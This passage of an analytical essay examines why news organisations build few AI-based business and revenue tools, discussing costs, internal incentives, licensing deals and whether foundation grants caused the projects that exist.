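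Yakupov disagrees, at least about anything more complicated than a chat window. He told Langer that such work still takes "some rocket science", and that organizations without outside funding rarely get past the simplest use, generating text.

They may both be right, because Padejski is talking about prototypes and Yakupov about working systems. A tool that drafts headlines is nearly finished once the drafts are good. A paywall has to connect to the subscriber database, page-view records and the payment system, and respond in a fraction of a second. A mistake can lock out paying customers. Cheap coding tools help with all of this, but someone at the newsroom still has to understand the old systems and be available when a connection fails.

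The fellows' experience fits this account. The Lenfest Institute says their job has shifted from building tools to coaching colleagues as AI has become easier to use. Mark Chonofsky, the fellow at Chicago Public Media, says a lot of the work is sitting with people and fixing software that doesn't suit their particular jobs.

Running costs are usually smaller than the cost of that labor. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive photographs at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500. A big-city newspaper can manage that, but it would use up just over a quarter of an average grant of $50,000.

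If the cost of building were the main obstacle, business projects should have become more common as it fell. Counting the catalogue's projects by launch year, excluding the grantees, would show whether they did. Yakupov predicted that the industry would turn from production toward distribution and making money. When asked, he said his database did not yet show this shift.

### Nobody in charge of the business model

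Werdmuller's explanation has little to do with AI. The product teams that might run such experiments usually don't control the business model, so they need other departments to agree.

The paywall example shows why this is difficult. The plan gains $12,000 a month in subscriptions and loses $4,800 in advertising. The company makes more money overall, but the head of advertising, whose bonus may depend on advertising revenue, is worse off. Editors may object to putting an important investigation behind the paywall, and the engineers have to take time away from other work. Unless one person can overrule all of them, the easiest choice is to do nothing. By contrast, a reporter can start using AI to transcribe interviews without asking anyone.

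The American Journalism Project also reports that newsrooms made the most progress when their executives were closely involved, and it recruited people from the business side for its revenue groups. The Independent's Bulletin, which now brings in a large part of the company's AI revenue, had strong support from senior leaders. This evidence is suggestive, but I would expect most projects to do better with an enthusiastic boss, whatever their purpose.

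### Time, money and willingness

Many newsrooms are short of time and money. The number of American counties with no locally based professional news source grew by 12% in 2026, to 238, and more than two newspapers closed for every outlet that opened, according to a Northwestern University report covered by the Los Angeles Times. An editor who may not make payroll next month is unlikely to spend months testing subscription offers.

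But a shortage of money should hold back editorial projects too, so it explains the gap only if business projects cost more or take longer to show results. They often do take longer, since a membership campaign may need a year, whereas transcription saves an hour on the first day. However, the American Journalism Project's average grant in 2024 was less than the yearly salary of Cleveland.com's AI rewrite specialist. If $50,000 was enough to get a newsroom started, the assigned subject, deadline and project manager may have mattered as much as the money.

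Donations are among the easiest results to count. A newsroom can send half its supporters its old fundraising letter and the other half one written with AI, and see which half gives more. FT Strategies points out that the return on AI spending is still hard to measure, especially for early projects, but that doesn't explain the lack of fundraising tools well.

Newsrooms also seem to want new revenue. According to Nieman Lab's account of Felix Simon's research, they took up AI partly because they hoped for better business models. Ethical objections should be weaker on the business side. Newspack reports that The Beacon, an American Journalism Project grantee, bars AI from writing editorial content but allows it to write fundraising messages.

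### Deals and lawsuits

A newsroom can respond to the business threat without building anything, by selling an AI company the right to use its articles or suing the company for having already used them. Padejski's catalogue covers what newsrooms built, so it is unlikely to include these deals and lawsuits.

Licensing deals make up almost two-fifths of AI For Newsroom's entries about money. The database counts each participating publisher separately, and Langer found that nearly all of these entries belong to only seven programs. The programs include OpenAI's agreements with News Corp and the Associated Press, Meta's with Le Monde and CNN, and a program run by the AI search company Perplexity, whose members range from Der Spiegel to the Texas Tribune.

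Most publishers expect income from AI companies to help only a little. Some companies, including Microsoft, are considering paying publishers each time an AI system uses their work. At a hypothetical price of one cent per use, the imaginary news site that lost $900,000 in its first year would need 90 million uses to cover that loss. A site that size would probably struggle to get even a tenth as many.

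Licensing and lawsuits therefore make newsrooms look less passive than the catalogue does, but they don't solve the problem Padejski describes. Although they may bring in money for past and present articles, they don't give a newsroom a closer relationship with its readers or something new to sell them.

### Whether the grants caused the projects

Funders may choose newsrooms that would have built business tools anyway. Suppose 20 of 60 newsrooms are keen to experiment with their business. Without grants, eight of those 20 and two of the other 40 would build something. If a funder gives grants to the 20 keen newsrooms and 16 of them build something, the grants have doubled the number from eight to 16. An outsider who compares the 80% rate among funded newsrooms with the 5% rate among the rest would wrongly conclude that grants make newsrooms 16 times as likely to experiment.

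The American Journalism Project's grantees look like the keen newsrooms in this example. A newsroom that already has a fundraiser is much more likely to want a fundraising tool, and the organization has paid for business staff from the start. Its first 11 grants totaled $8.5 million, and most funded at least two new revenue and fundraising jobs at each newsroom, according to Nieman Lab's *Here are the American Journalism Project’s first 11 recipients* (2019).

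Lenfest also selects for technical ability. It gave $150,000 to The San Francisco Standard, a newsroom of 63 people whose main early backer was a billionaire investor. Friedlich said in Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* that the Standard received the grant because it had the "engineering capabilities" to create new tools. The Standard wants to build an AI-based app that increases subscriptions. It might have tried this without the grant, but the grant requires it to share what it learns with other newsrooms.

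Some evidence suggests that the grants changed what newsrooms worked on. The American Journalism Project describes its first group as working on editorial processes, public-facing products, trust and finding stories in meeting transcripts. In the next round, it assigned some newsrooms to work on revenue. At least six newsrooms were in both groups, and all of them came from the same portfolio, so differences in temperament between newsrooms can't easily explain the shift toward revenue. The comparison is imperfect because a later account mentions fundraising among the early experiments, and the models improved between the two rounds.

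The grants probably did both. They went to newsrooms that had the staff and the interest to work on their business, and then gave those newsrooms a reason to do it now. That supports a weaker version of Werdmuller's claim, that outside help leads to more business projects. It doesn't show that newsrooms without help can't or won't build them, and publishers such as NZZ and Schibsted had built them years before these programs existed.

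### Comparing funded and unfunded newsrooms

The best way to measure the effect of a grant would be to draw lots among applicants. A funder with 40 suitable applicants and money for 20 could choose at random, then count the business projects in each group two years later. Funders who dislike leaving the choice to chance could pick the strongest few applicants themselves and draw lots among the rest.

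If grants aren't awarded by lottery, researchers could compare newsrooms that narrowly won one with those that narrowly missed out. They could also compare newsrooms within the American Journalism Project. If it supports 54 newsrooms and 31 have had direct AI grants, the other 23 are a useful comparison group because they have had much of the same help with their business. If half the newsrooms with AI grants and 15% of the others had built a business tool, the difference would be too large to put down to chance, but a difference between 30% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

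Researchers should also revisit these newsrooms after the funding ends. The first two-year Lenfest fellowships are ending now. Friedlich expects no more than half of the 11 newsrooms to return for the next round, so several will soon have to decide whether to pay an AI engineer themselves. They will also have to pay for the computing. The Inquirer's technology chief, Matt Boggie, said he would much rather experiment with OpenAI's credits than "on my own dime", Abu-Fadel reports.

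A newsroom should drop an experiment that didn't work, so a tool that disappears after its grant ends doesn't necessarily show that outside help failed. Researchers would need to find out why the tool ended and how many tools of the same age built without grants had also disappeared. They should also look for a second business project that the newsroom started with its own money, because a newsroom that has learned to experiment with its business should eventually do so without a grant.
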